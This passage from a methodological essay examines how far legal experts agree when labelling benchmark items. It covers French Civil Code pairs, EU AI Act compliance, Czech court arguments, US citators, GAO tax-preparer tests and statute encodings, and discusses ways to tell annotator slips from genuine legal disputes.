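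To make the benchmark difficult, the pairs were filtered with o3, which removed most of the plainly irrelevant passages before the experts began work. The remaining passages were convincing enough to pass a capable model's filter, and such passages are also the most likely to divide people.

A control sample shows how large the effect was. The same annotators labelled 100 pairs that o3 had rejected. Annotator 1 said no to all of them and Annotator 2 to 98, so they agreed on 98%. (Kappa for this sample is 0, because Annotator 1 never said yes.)

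If experts agreed on 66.6% of the pairs that o3 accepted and 98% of the rest, they would agree on about 95% of the whole pool of 40,566 candidates. This estimate is rough because neither sample was a simple random draw. Two experts given the same instructions disagree on a third of the items after the o3 filter and on perhaps a twentieth before it. Disagreement falls when a bar examiner removes doubtful questions and rises when a benchmark builder looks for difficult ones.

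The filter also limits what the results can show about models. o3 had accepted every pair whose gold answer is "no", so a model that reasons like o3 is at a disadvantage. Floro and colleagues therefore left o3 out of the final tests. The largest model they tested has 70 billion parameters, and stronger models might make different mistakes.

### Applying a statute to facts

Two other studies come closer to SARA's task, because they asked experts whether the facts satisfied a legal rule. The first, *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), used a model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented AI systems, such as credit-scoring software. Each excerpt concerns one article of the EU's AI Act, and the model was instructed to make about a third of the systems compliant and to plant a violation in the rest. Six people with legal training, from students to qualified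 lawyers, attended a training session on the Act. Three of them then rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely).

Krippendorff's alpha was 0.651. Marino and colleagues call this moderate but too low for strong conclusions, and they attribute the disagreement to the subjectivity of legal judgement. Some of the disagreement came from differences in strictness, as with the French annotators. One annotator's scores were 0.917 points low on average and another's were 0.6 points high, a gap of about one and a half points on a five-point scale. Without these two annotators, alpha would have been 0.786. Marino and colleagues kept them in to avoid choosing data after seeing the results.

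The experts disagreed most about whether a credit-scoring system complied with article 9, which requires providers to manage the risks of their systems. Two experts gave it a 5 and the third gave it a 1. The gold score is the median, so it is 5, the same as if all three had been certain that the system complied. A model that gave the same score as the dissenting expert would be four points off, the largest error possible on this scale. The annotators could mark an excerpt as difficult to score, but few of them did. Asking experts to flag their own doubts may therefore miss many of the items on which they disagree.

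Most of the disagreements were much smaller. Even for articles 10 and 15, which produced the most disagreement, the standard deviation of the three scores averaged only a little over 0.6 points. One expert's 4 and another's 5 are different scores, but both experts think the system probably complies. A yes-or-no question would have removed some of these differences and made others harder to dismiss, because an expert who gave a 3 would have had to choose yes or no.

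The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts' median score more closely than the experts' alpha might suggest. Its weighted kappa was 0.863, and it was more than a point away on only seven excerpts. This doesn't show that Gemini understands the Act better than the lawyers, because the median of three scores is little affected by one unusual opinion and is therefore easier to match than any one expert's score. Kappa and alpha are also different measures. In addition, the experts could look things up, while the models had only the excerpt, a description of the system and the article.

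Agreement was far lower in *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024), where three experts judged whether online posts were prosecutable under a broadly worded Greek criminal statute. Their average agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance. They differed, among other things, over how likely a post was to incite violence and where defamation ends and hate speech begins. Agreement was higher elsewhere in the study, where two of the experts reached 0.59 for Italy and 0.61 for the UK.

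The contrast with the AI Act study is hard to explain from the agreement figures alone. The Greek experts answered a yes/no question about messy real posts, while the AI Act experts answered a graded question about documents with planted faults. Any of these differences could have contributed to the contrast, as could the wording of the two laws.

### The same annotators, from 0.20 to 0.95

Koref and colleagues kept the annotators the same and varied the question. They studied 272 decisions of the two Czech supreme courts to find out whether the judges are formalistic, meaning they stick closely to the wording of rules. Suppose an appeal is due within 15 days, and a lawyer who was in hospital files on day 16. A formalistic judge dismisses the appeal because the statute contains no exception, while a less formalistic one might accept it out of fairness.

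Four law students, led by a doctoral student, marked which of eight types of argument each paragraph contained. At least two of them marked each decision independently. They had practised for five weeks on more than 60 other decisions, using guidelines that the team had refined on over 200 pilot decisions. Koref and colleagues report a version of Krippendorff's alpha adapted to marking passages of text, separately for the two parts of the work.

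| Type of argument | First part | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier court decisions | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Legal scholarship | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Legislative history | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| Legal principles and values | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Purpose of the law | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Wording of the law | 0.54 | 0.28 |
| Place in the legal system | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| Practical consequences | 0.20 | 0.21 |

A court that relies on an earlier decision normally cites it, so the students could recognise the argument without much interpretation. An argument from practical consequences has no such marker. If a judge remarks that a different ruling would flood the courts with claims, the remark might be a reason for the decision or just an observation.

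Rarity cannot be the main reason for the low agreement here, although rare labels can lower a coefficient, as in the lopsided set of 100 items earlier. The students agreed far better about arguments from legal scholarship, which occur in only 68 of the 9,183 paragraphs, than about arguments from the wording of the law, which occur in 108.

Koref and colleagues tried more training, better definitions, more examples, merged labels and flowcharts, but agreement on the three worst types of argument improved only modestly. They conclude that most of the disagreements were reasonable, with good arguments for either label, and that clear mistakes were rare. Nobody outside the project checked this assessment, but the figures are consistent with it. If careless reading had been the cause, there should have been more disagreement on the other types of argument, and practice should have reduced it.

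The students also labelled each whole decision as formalistic or not, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65. When they disagreed, they had to discuss the case and propose a solution, which a senior researcher could overrule. For the types of argument, the senior researcher chose between the labels the students had proposed. Unlike the builders in Braun's review, Koref and colleagues published every annotator's labels alongside the final ones, so other researchers can see which decisions the students disagreed on.

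### Three citators on the same precedents

Lawyers rely on expert labels when they check whether a precedent still stands. They use a citator, a commercial service that reports how later courts have treated a case, for example by overruling or criticising it. Paul Hellyer compared the three main US citators, Shepard's, KeyCite and BCite, in a study that LLRX's *Is it a “Good” Case?* (2019) summarises. He took 357 instances in which at least one service reported that a later decision had treated an earlier one negatively. All three reported negative treatment in only 53 of them (15%), and they agreed on the kind of negative treatment in about 11%.

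The 15% is a poor measure of how often citators agree in general, because Hellyer's sample leaves out every citation that all three services considered harmless, and there must be many of those. Including them would have made the percentage much higher, for the same reason that the French experts agreed on 98% of the pairs that o3 had rejected.

Many of the mismatches were plain errors. Hellyer read the decisions and concluded that Shepard's and KeyCite had each missed or mislabelled about a third of the negative treatments, and BCite over two-thirds. The sample included four cases that the US Supreme Court later overruled. According to LLRX, each service mislabelled at least one of them, and one mislabelled three. Competent lawyers would hardly ever disagree about whether the Supreme Court had expressly overruled a case.

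Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, reused Hellyer's annotations to test language models. They dropped the instances he had marked as ambiguous, where reasonable experts might disagree, which left 329. If they started with all 357, Hellyer had judged only 28 of them, or about 8%, to be ambiguous, although the services failed to agree on 85% of the sample.

The fine distinctions were harder to make. Demir and Canbaz found the full text of the later decision for 239 of the remaining instances, and for 46 of these (19%), Hellyer had accepted more than one label. For example, he considered both "criticized" and "questioned" fair descriptions of how a court had treated a precedent. The benchmark counts a model as right if it gives any acceptable label. This is sensible, but a second expert would make it more convincing, because the acceptable labels are still one person's view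 of what other experts would accept.

### Comparing the figures

Three further studies found higher agreement or reported how they improved it, and their methods help explain why published figures vary so much. In *ANNOTARES* (2026), annotators marked the logical structure of sentences in three German statutes, on student grants, building and data protection. They did not have to decide whether a rule applied to particular facts. The researchers compared each annotator with the lead author, and alpha ranged from 0.893 to 0.926 across the statutes. Before calculating agreement, the researchers removed seven sentences that annotators had flagged.

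In *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026), three legal analysts judged whether an authority supports the sentence that cites it. The researchers had deliberately altered some of the citations. All three analysts agreed on 86% of the medium-difficulty alterations in one data set, but that was only six of seven items. The analysts had also helped to design the categories of citation, so they probably already shared an understanding of the task.

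*Modeling Legal Reasoning* (2023) gives the clearest account of how agreement rises during a project. Four law students labelled paragraphs from US court opinions according to how the court interpreted a statute. The team calculated agreement every week, discussed the paragraphs with the most disagreement, and rewrote its instructions. Agreement rose after the team added a chart that broke the decision into a series of questions. The final data set excludes paragraphs labelled before agreement was decent.

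It is reasonable for annotators to talk through their differences, because they will then apply the categories more consistently, and a data set needs consistent labels. But the resulting figure measures agreement among people who have learned one team's conventions. Another four lawyers, with only the legal texts, might agree much less. Some of the conventions could also settle questions that the law leaves open, as an encoder's choices do.

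| Study | What the experts judged | Who judged | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floro and colleagues | Whether a passage applies an article of the French Civil Code (1,015 pairs that o3 had accepted) | Two researchers with legal training | Cohen's kappa | 0.33 (66.6% agreement) |
| Floro and colleagues | The same question (100 pairs that o3 had rejected) | The same two | Percentage agreement | 98% |
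| Marino and colleagues | Whether an AI system complies with the EU's AI Act (120 excerpts) | Three of six people with legal training | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.651 |
| *Hate Speech According to the Law* | Whether a post is prosecutable under Greek law | Three experts | Average agreement, where 0 is chance | 0.19 |
| Koref and colleagues | Types of argument in Czech decisions (272 decisions) | At least two law students | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.20 to 0.95 |
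| Koref and colleagues | Whether a decision is formalistic (the same 272) | The law students | Cohen's kappa | 0.65 |
| Hellyer, in LLRX | Whether a later court treated a precedent negatively (357 instances) | Three commercial citators | All three report negative treatment | 15% |
| *ANNOTARES* | Logical structure of German statutes | The lead author and each other annotator | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.893 to 0.926 |
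| *Is this Citation on Point?* | Whether an altered citation supports a sentence (seven items) | Three legal analysts | All three agree | 86% |

An average over this table would be meaningless because it would mix percentages with chance-corrected coefficients, and questions that a citation can answer with questions about whether a post might provoke violence. Even within one column, the figures depend heavily on which items the researchers chose and how long they trained the annotators.

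The "experts" in the table also vary widely, and include students, researchers who labelled their own data, and companies with teams of editors. Ordinary readers would be a different group. In *Disagreeable Privacy Policies*, Reidenberg, Breaux and colleagues found a gap between what privacy policies mean and what users understand them to mean. They thought the gap was wide enough that the policies might be misleading the public. That is a reason to get gold answers from lawyers instead of users when the question is what a policy means in law, but it doesn't show how often the lawyers would agree with each other.

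Experts applied a statute to facts only in the studies of the AI Act and Greek hate speech law, and neither law much resembles a table of tax rates. No study had several tax lawyers independently answer short invented cases like SARA's. Agreement on SARA would probably be much higher than 66.6%, because Holzenberger wrote the stories to be clear. But even a little disagreement would matter. If two tax lawyers disagreed on 5% of the 272 yes/no cases in Kordjamshidi and colleagues' tests, they would disagree on about 14, as many as Gemini 3 Pro got wrong.

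## How can a mistake be told from a real dispute?

Suppose two tax lawyers disagreed on 14 of those 272 cases. The count alone wouldn't show that 14 cases are contested. If each lawyer misread a different seven cases, they would disagree on 14 even with identical views of the law. The count could also miss contested cases, because two lawyers will often agree on a question that divides their profession.

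Bryan Garner, who edits *Black's Law Dictionary*, argues in *Ambiguity in Law* that persistent disagreement among careful readers is evidence that a text is ambiguous. A benchmark builder therefore has to check whether the readers were careful and whether they still disagree after a second look.

### How much a small panel can miss

Let p be the share of all competent experts who would answer yes to an item. If a builder picks k of them at random, the probability that they all answer yes is p^k, and the probability that they all answer no is (1 − p)^k. The probability of a unanimous panel is the sum of the two:

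p^k + (1 − p)^k

If experts split 70/30 on a question, the probability that two randomly chosen experts agree is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The probability that all agree is 0.7³ + 0.3³ = 0.37 for three experts and 0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ = 0.17 for five.

| Split among all experts | Two agree | Three agree | Five agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 70/30 | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| 90/10 | 82% | 73% | 59% |

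If 14 of the 272 cases split tax lawyers 70/30, a pair of lawyers would disagree on only about six of them.

Unanimity in a small panel is weak evidence that an item is settled. If 20 of 100 items split experts 70/30 and all experts agree on the other 80, two experts who make no mistakes will agree on those 80 and on about 12 of the 20. Contested items then make up 13% of the items on which the pair agrees, not much less than the 20% in the whole set. When five such experts all agree, the share falls to 4%.

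A builder would need nine experts to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one dissent on a question that splits experts 70/30, and 29 on one that splits them 90/10. Most of the legal studies in the previous section used two or three. But larger panels also produce more slips. If each expert slips on 5% of items, a panel of 29 will contain at least one dissenter on 77% of settled items, so the builder still needs a way to recognise slips.

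### Nineteen visits to tax preparers

The calculation assumes that experts reach their answers independently. Experts who share a misconception will agree more often than it predicts.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had to tell mistakes from legitimate differences when it tested commercial tax preparers in early 2014. McTigue (2014), in *Paid Tax Return Preparers*, described the test to a Senate committee. Undercover investigators visited 19 offices and told one of two invented stories at each, about a waitress or a mechanic. GAO had worked out the correct returns and checked them with Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation. It had also told the investigators how to answer the preparers' questions, so that differences in the facts wouldn't produce legitimately different returns. Only two of the 19 preparers calculated the correct refund.

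The waitress had cash tips that her employer hadn't reported, and two children, only one of whom lived with her. Her correct refund was $3,804. Ten preparers worked on her return.

| Refund compared with the correct amount | Preparers | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Between $52 too low and $17 too high | 3 | Small differences (GAO counted one return as correct) |
| $654 too high | 4 | Left out the cash tips |
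| $3,718 too high | 3 | Left out the tips and claimed a credit for the child who lived elsewhere |

The most common answer was $4,458, so a builder who settled the question by vote would have stored the wrong gold answer. Of the 45 possible pairs among the ten preparers, nine have refunds that match to the dollar, and all nine pairs are wrong. A builder who looked only at the low agreement might have concluded that the item was contested, although nothing in GAO's account suggests that the law on tips or on the child was in doubt.

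Some of the preparers' remarks explain their answers better than the amounts do. One misunderstood the law and told the waitress that she didn't need to report tips missing from her wage statement. Two others showed the mechanic what his refund would be with and without his side income, then left the income out. They evidently knew that it affected the tax, so leaving it out wasn't a slip either.

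Preparers could also reach the right answer for the wrong reason. All 19 correctly claimed no credit for childcare, but many told the mechanic he couldn't claim it because he didn't have the childminder's Social Security number. He and his wife were actually ineligible because they had paid for childcare while they ran errands, and the credit only covers care that allows the parents to work or look for work. If the couple had paid for care during working hours, those preparers would probably have given the wrong answer.

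None of this shows how often tax lawyers make mistakes. GAO visited only businesses with ten or more locations, excluded law and accounting firms, and warned that 19 visits can't represent the industry. Most US states let anyone prepare tax returns for money, whatever their training.

### Asking the same person twice

Someone who labels the same item twice should repeat a considered opinion but is unlikely to repeat a slip. Van Dijck, Aguilera and Chakravarthy (2024) applied this idea in *Deciphering disagreement in the annotation of EU legislation*, a study of 200 provisions from EU regulations. Eight law students, working in groups of two or three, marked certain types of passage, such as obligations, rights, and references to other laws. They had first gone through more than ten rounds of training, until the researchers judged that they no longer disagreed because they interpreted the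 guidelines differently. After finishing the 200 provisions, each student labelled 20 of them again, apparently without remembering them.

The table gives Cohen's kappa for references, which two students marked, and Krippendorff's alpha for the other types, which three marked. The last column gives the kappa between each student's labels and their own earlier ones.

| Type of passage | First labels | After the students' revisions | After the arbiter's revisions | Agreement with own earlier labels |
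|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.77, 0.91 |
| If-then statements | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.39, 0.51, −0.08 |
| Obligations | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.39, 0.54, 0.56 |
| Rights | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.62, 1.00, 1.00 |
| Prohibitions | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.98 | None in the 20 provisions |
| Powers | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.64 | −0.05, 0.00, none marked |

For obligations and if-then statements, the students agreed with one another more than with their own earlier labels. On if-then statements, one student had kappas of 0.71 and 0.79 with two other students, but −0.08 with their own earlier labels. Van Dijck and colleagues conclude that the students found more than one label justified, reasoning that careless or confused students would not have agreed so well with one another.

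That argument has a gap, because the students' agreement with one another comes from the first labelling, and they may have been less careful the second time, after 30 to 50 hours of work. Real doubt about the right label doesn't fully explain the figures either, since someone torn between two labels has no reason to match a colleague's choice more often than her own earlier one. More likely, something changed between the two rounds, such as how the student divided long sentences into statements, or the 20 provisions were unusually difficult.

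Rights show the opposite pattern, with students agreeing with themselves but less well with one another. A real dispute would produce this pattern, but so would a lasting misunderstanding. The guidelines distinguish a right from a permission by whether the entitlement is "inherent", and each student could have interpreted that word differently and then applied their interpretation consistently. There is also very little data, since one of the students with a perfect score had marked only one right in the 20 provisions.

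Rare labels also pull these kappas down, as in the lopsided set of 100 items. Two students had a kappa of −0.05 on passages that rank one law above another, although 90% of their own labels matched. Repeat labelling therefore needs more than 20 provisions if the type of passage is rare.

### Second looks and arbiters

Before the repeat labelling, van Dijck and colleagues let the students revise their first labels. The researchers told the students where their labels differed, but not what anyone else had marked, and asked them not to consult each other. This should remove slips while putting little pressure on a student who has a good reason for a different label to change it.

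Agreement on prohibitions rose from 0.49 to 0.71. The three students had first marked 14, nine and eight prohibitions, and after revision they had 15, 13 and 12. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from students finding passages that they had overlooked. On if-then statements and rights, however, agreement fell slightly. If slips had caused most of those disagreements, a second look should have reduced them. (The text of the study describes the increase as covering all categories, but its own figures don't bear this out.)

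The procedure would work less well for a yes/no question. Telling a lawyer that her only colleague disagrees also reveals the colleague's answer, and she may give up a defensible view just to agree with her colleague. A builder could instead ask each lawyer to recheck a mix of agreed and disputed items without saying which are which. If she also changed her answer on many of the agreed items, the builder would know that some of her changes were not corrections of mistakes.

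In the last stage, one of the researchers acted as arbiter. He was supposed to correct only the labels that broke the guidelines and leave real disagreements alone. Afterwards, hardly any disagreement remained on prohibitions, and agreement on obligations had risen from 0.73 to 0.89. Van Dijck and colleagues found these scores suspiciously high and concluded that the arbiter had probably applied his own interpretation. The French adjudicator who rejected nearly every disputed pair may have done the same. When an arbiter has to choose a label, the data set records a correction whether the rejected label was a mistake or a reasonable alternative.

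Even the disagreements that remained after the arbiter's review were often not about law. One student counted technical standards such as ISO/IEC 15415:2011 as law and another didn't, because of a gap in the guidelines. The students couldn't tell whether a provision allowing traders to keep selling existing stocks "until they are exhausted" was an exception to another rule, because they saw only that provision. They also disagreed about whether "EUR 5/100 kg" was one quantity or two.

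Other cases were closer to a legal dispute. The provision "Member States shall establish a legal and administrative framework" could impose an obligation or confer a power, and it may well do both. Yet two lawyers who label it differently may still agree about what a member state has to do. An arbiter would help more by recording what kind of problem caused each disagreement and keeping both labels where neither was a mistake.

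### Looking for causes in human rights cases

In *From Dissonance to Insights*, Xu and colleagues investigated why two experts disagreed about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They used ten of the 50 cases to refine the instructions and the other 40 to measure agreement. Many applicants claimed violations of several articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, so the 40 cases gave 76 pairs of case and article. For each pair, the experts predicted whether the court would find a violation and highlighted the words in the facts that supported their prediction.

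Cohen's kappa for the highlighted words averaged only 0.24 and ranged from −0.03 to 0.56. The facts averaged 2,764 words, so the experts had a lot of room to differ. The first expert highlighted 485 words per pair and the second highlighted 373.

Xu and colleagues divided the possible causes of disagreement into data causes and annotator causes. Data causes include law that allows several interpretations, facts that the court's staff summarised unclearly, and information missing from the task. Annotator causes include careless work, personal views, and changes of opinion over time. The researchers couldn't observe most of these directly, so they chose features of the cases as possible proxies and compared the average kappa with and without each feature.

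| Feature of the pair | Possible cause | Average kappa without it | Average kappa with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's database omits the allegation, usually because it is secondary | Missing information | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| The allegation concerns article 6, on fair trials | Missing information | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| The judges were not unanimous | Unsettled law | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| The court listed the case as a key case | Unsettled law | 0.24 | 0.25 |

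The biggest difference came from secondary allegations. The experts knew which article the applicant relied on, but reported that they also needed to know whether it was the main complaint. Article 6 has many parts, and nobody had told them which part was at issue. Agreement was also lower when the facts had more paragraphs (correlation −0.27). Xu and colleagues conclude that the disagreements came mainly from missing information about the legal context. A better description of the task could therefore remove some of the disagreement, even between specialists.

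The study is less informative about unsettled law. The experts agreed more on cases where the judges had split, and Xu and colleagues suggest that the law may have settled since. But the cases date from 2019 to 2022 and the study from 2023, so the law had little time to settle. A split vote may instead be a poor predictor of whether experts will highlight the same facts, because two judges can rely on the same facts and draw opposite conclusions. Normal legal uncertainty could therefore have caused many of the disagreements without showing up in this test.

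Averages like these also can't show whether a particular disagreement is a mistake or a real dispute. If one expert highlights that police held the applicant for six days and the other doesn't, a low kappa for such cases won't show whether the second expert overlooked the sentence or thought it irrelevant. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that written reasons might be a better way to find out.

### Judging one another's reasons

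*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) uses annotators' written reasons to tell mistakes from real disputes. The researchers chose 500 items that had received more than one label in earlier work. Each item pairs two everyday English sentences rather than legal text, and annotators label it entailment, contradiction or neutral, the same three labels used in ContractNLI.

In the first round, four annotators gave every item one or more labels and wrote a sentence to justify each label. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the reasons for an item, including their own, without names, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who had given it accepted their own reason the second time.

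The annotators had given the 500 items 878 different labels. They withdrew 129 (15%), which left an average of 1.5 labels per item. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50, so the annotators still disagreed a great deal after removing what they recognised as their own mistakes. Keeping only the reasons that at least two of the other three annotators accepted raised alpha to 0.69. This second increase is partly automatic, because removing labels that the other annotators reject inevitably brings the remaining labels closer to their views.

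For legal items, this procedure could separate mistakes from real disputes, which look the same in the labels. The annotator who placed Alice's stepmother under the subsection for parents would probably withdraw that answer after reading a colleague's note that stepparents come under the next one. The disagreement over Charlie's year at boarding school is more likely to remain. A lawyer who counts only the days at home can see why someone else would treat school as a temporary absence, and still prefer to count days. If both lawyers accept each other's reasons as competent, the builder has much better evidence that the item is contested than a split vote provides.

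But an annotator who withdraws a reason hasn't always made a mistake. One text in the data set says that newspaper inserts might cost as little as five or six cents each, and annotators had to judge the claim that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose "contradiction" because the text gives a price in cents, not dollars. A month later, after seeing a colleague's point that the text gives only the lowest price, this annotator rejected their own reason, although two of the other three accepted it. The label counts as an error. A lawyer might likewise abandon an argument because she has read a stronger one, while still thinking that a reasonable court could accept the first, and the form should let her record that.

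Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which labels the annotators would withdraw. They ranked the labels from most to least suspicious in several ways and checked the top 100 each time. Ranking by how few other annotators approved the reasons for a label found 47 errors, and ranking by how few annotators had chosen the label found 42. GPT-4, which read the reasons, found 46. A random 100 labels would contain about 15 errors. These methods help to find errors, but somebody still defended more than half of the flagged labels a month later, so a benchmark builder who deleted unpopular labels would remove many legitimate ones.

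The annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and one of the researchers. Each spent about 26 hours writing labels and reasons and another 15 hours judging reasons, for a total of roughly five minutes per item. A tax case that requires a lawyer to check the regulations will take much longer, so a benchmark builder might use the full procedure only for disputed items and a random sample of the agreed ones. The random sample would help catch errors that people share, like the waitress's missing tips. At least one person reviewing it would need to know the right answer, since annotators who share a misconception will approve one another's reasons.

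### Separating the sources statistically

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to estimate how much each source of disagreement contributes. In their model, whether a person gives the correct label depends on the item's difficulty, the person's stable habits, and momentary lapses such as those from tiredness. When they counted every departure from the consensus label as an error, the variance was much larger between items (0.55) than between annotators (0.09) or between the two rounds (0.05).

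Chew and colleagues then compared two definitions of error. When they counted departures from the consensus as errors, the odds of an error were about nine times as high on ambiguous items as on others. When they counted an answer as an error only if the annotator later rejected their own reasons for it, the odds were about a third lower on ambiguous items. Annotators therefore still stood by many answers that a single gold label marks as wrong. The size of the contrast is uncertain because the researchers identified the ambiguous items from the annotations themselves, which may have produced part of the difference.

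They also propose a test of whether a task has one truth or several, based on who accepts whose reasons. If some items confuse everyone about equally, that is evidence for a single truth. If particular pairs of annotators consistently accept each other's reasons and reject those of others, that is evidence for several. The test could be useful in law, where one group of lawyers might stick to a statute's wording while another gives more weight to its purpose.

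However, the test could miss a question that is open for everyone. Any competent lawyer might be unsure whether a toy car is a vehicle, without belonging to a group that favors one answer. The test would classify this as a difficult item with one answer, although on Hart's account the rule does not yet determine the answer.

### Can people report ambiguity directly?

Asking experts only whether an item is ambiguous would save a lot of work, but the annotators in the AI Act study seldom flagged their own doubts. Judges don't seem to report ambiguity reliably either. Garner observes that they define a provision as ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable interpretation, but are very reluctant to call one ambiguous when they have a case to decide. A court's statement that a text is clear is therefore weak evidence that lawyers agreed about it.

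Part of the trouble may be that a reader who calls a statute ambiguous can mean either that they are unsure how to read it or that they expect other people to disagree about it. *Ambiguity about Ambiguity* (Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani, 2010) surveyed nearly 1,000 law students to see whether the difference matters. When the students judged whether a text was ambiguous in their own minds, their policy preferences strongly biased their answers. A follow-up paper by the same researchers, *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation* (2011), found that asking how ordinary readers would understand a statute reduced the influence of policy preferences.

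The bias may be weaker for invented tax cases, since few people care whether a fictional taxpayer gets a deduction. The second kind of question is still better for a benchmark, but it shouldn't ask about "ordinary readers", because the tax code defines terms such as "qualifying child" in its own way. A benchmark builder could instead ask each expert how many out of ten tax lawyers, given the same sources, would answer yes.

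This would also help with small panels. If three lawyers all answer yes but each predicts that three in ten colleagues would answer no, the builder learns of a possible split that the votes alone would not show. The lawyers could easily be wrong about their colleagues, so the builder should give a sample of the items to a larger panel and compare its votes with the predictions.

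## Do different people encode the same statute alike?

SARA has a single encoding, so nobody knows how much of it a second team would have written differently. This matters more for a program than for one label, because a program applies its author's choices to every case run through it. In *Specification languages for computational laws versus basic legal principles*, Guintchev, Joosten and colleagues (2025) trace the problem to the gaps and ambiguities that ordinary language leaves in laws that software has to enforce. Coders can therefore read the same law in several ways. A few experiments have measured how much the resulting programs differ.

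### 52 programs for speeding tickets

In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*, a chapter of the book *Robot Law*, Shay, Hartzog and colleagues tested whether speed limits, which seem to require only a comparison of two numbers, are easy to encode. They gave 52 programmers data from an hour-long commute and asked each to work alone on a program that counted the violations and issued mock tickets. According to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013), the programmers were third-year computer science students at West Point, the US military academy, and had two weeks. The speeds came from the on-board computer of a Toyota Prius, and a second file gave realistic speed limits.

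*Strict-ish liability*, a post on the University of Oxford blog Practical Ethics, reports that the number of tickets ranged from none to one for every sensor reading above the limit. The programmers all had the same speeds and limits, so they must have differed over something else. A programmer working with continuous sensor readings has to decide when one offence ends and the next begins, which a police officer with a speed gun seldom has to do.

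Suppose the limit is 55 mph and ten speed readings in a row are 54, 57, 58, 56, 55, 53, 59, 61, 57 and 54. Six are above the limit, in two separate stretches.

| Rule in the program | Tickets |
|---|---|
| One ticket for each reading above the limit | 6 |
| One ticket for each unbroken stretch above the limit | 2 |
| One ticket for each trip with any reading above the limit | 1 |
| A ticket only for readings more than 10 mph above the limit | 0 |

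The last rule resembles what police do, since most officers allow drivers 5 to 10 mph over the limit, as Ars Technica points out. Students told to implement "the letter of the law" found that their programs issued far more tickets than an officer would. On hilly roads, the car exceeded the limit even with cruise control set exactly at it.

The students had no legal training, so the spread probably exaggerates how much lawyers would differ. A traffic lawyer would be unlikely to defend issuing six tickets for ten readings. Some programs may also have had bugs. If a program issued no tickets, the student may have chosen a generous tolerance or reversed a comparison, and the count alone doesn't show which.

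Other students also received a detailed written specification, which a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy. Shay and colleagues recommend such specifications, along with rigorous testing, because programmers' choices can otherwise vary widely. Neither Ars Technica nor Practical Ethics gives ticket counts for each group, so their accounts don't show how much the specification helped, though it probably helped somewhat. But if a specification defines each stretch as one offence, the programs agree because its author has made that choice for everyone, perhaps with no more legal basis than the programmers had.

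### Three encodings of Australian copyright law

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) used three coders with legal training, all research assistants who had already worked together on turning Australian statutes into code. In late 2020 the coders spent two weeks encoding parts of the Copyright Act, with up to 7.5 hours for each week's sections. They had to assume that copyright existed in the work and to encode only the statute, without any case law.

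In Turnip, the language they used, a coder must first define a list of "atoms," which are statements that can be true or false, such as "the work is a computer program." The coder then combines atoms into if-then rules.

In the first week, the participants encoded four exceptions that allow fair dealing with a work for purposes such as research or study, or reporting the news. They couldn't communicate with one another. In the second week, they first met online for two hours and agreed on a list of key atoms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright is, when it exists and what infringes it.

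To compare two files, Witt and colleagues divided the number of atoms they shared by the average number of atoms per file. If one file has 60 atoms, the other has 40, and they share 10, the similarity is 10 / 50, or 20%. They did the same for rules, then repeated both calculations after removing words such as "the" from the files, making tenses and capitalization uniform, and repairing some rules that wouldn't run.

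| Average similarity between two coders | Week 1 | Week 2, after the meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as written | 4% | 58% |
| Atoms, after tidying | 40% | 85% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1% |
| Rules, after tidying | 17% | 39% |

The large increase for atoms is partly automatic, because everyone started from the same list in the second week. The rules are a better test of whether the meeting brought the encodings together, and they hardly matched as written. The 1% comes from a single pair of coders who had roughly one rule in common. Tidying raised the second week's figure to 39%, but it had also raised the first week's to 17%. The second week's sections may also have been easier to encode alike. Witt and colleagues warn that the two weeks aren't directly comparable and that three people are too few to generalise from.

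Two coders could agree about the law and still get a similarity of 0%, because the program that compared their files also counted differences in detail and notation. One participant represented "research or study" as one atom, while another used eight, separating research from study and works by lecturers from works by teachers. The language also allows the same thing to be written in several ways, so "If A or B, then C" can be one rule or two.

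But some differences that look stylistic affect the answer. Under section 31(1)(c), the owner of copyright in a literary work "other than a computer program" has the exclusive right to rent out sound recordings of it. Two participants encoded this differently. In the simplified version below, `~` means "not", `=>` means "then", and `>>` means that the first rule overrides the second.

```
First participant
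  literaryWork & ~computerProgram => rentalRight

Second participant
  general:    literaryWork => rentalRight
  exception:  computerProgram => ~rentalRight
  exception >> general
```

Witt and colleagues consider both approaches technically sound and the first one simpler. But in the logic they describe, a rule applies only once all its conditions have been established. The facts might establish that something is a literary work but not whether it is a computer program.

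| What the facts state | First participant's code | Second participant's code |
|---|---|---|
| The work is not a computer program | The right exists | The right exists |
| The work is a computer program | No conclusion | The right does not exist |
| Nothing either way | No conclusion | The right exists |

The first participant's rule can't apply in the last row, because no fact establishes that the work isn't a computer program. The second participant's general rule applies, and nothing triggers the exception. In Prolog, which treats whatever it cannot prove as false, the first rule would apply too. Two lawyers could agree about section 31 and still write these two programs, and they would notice the difference only if a fact were missing from a case.

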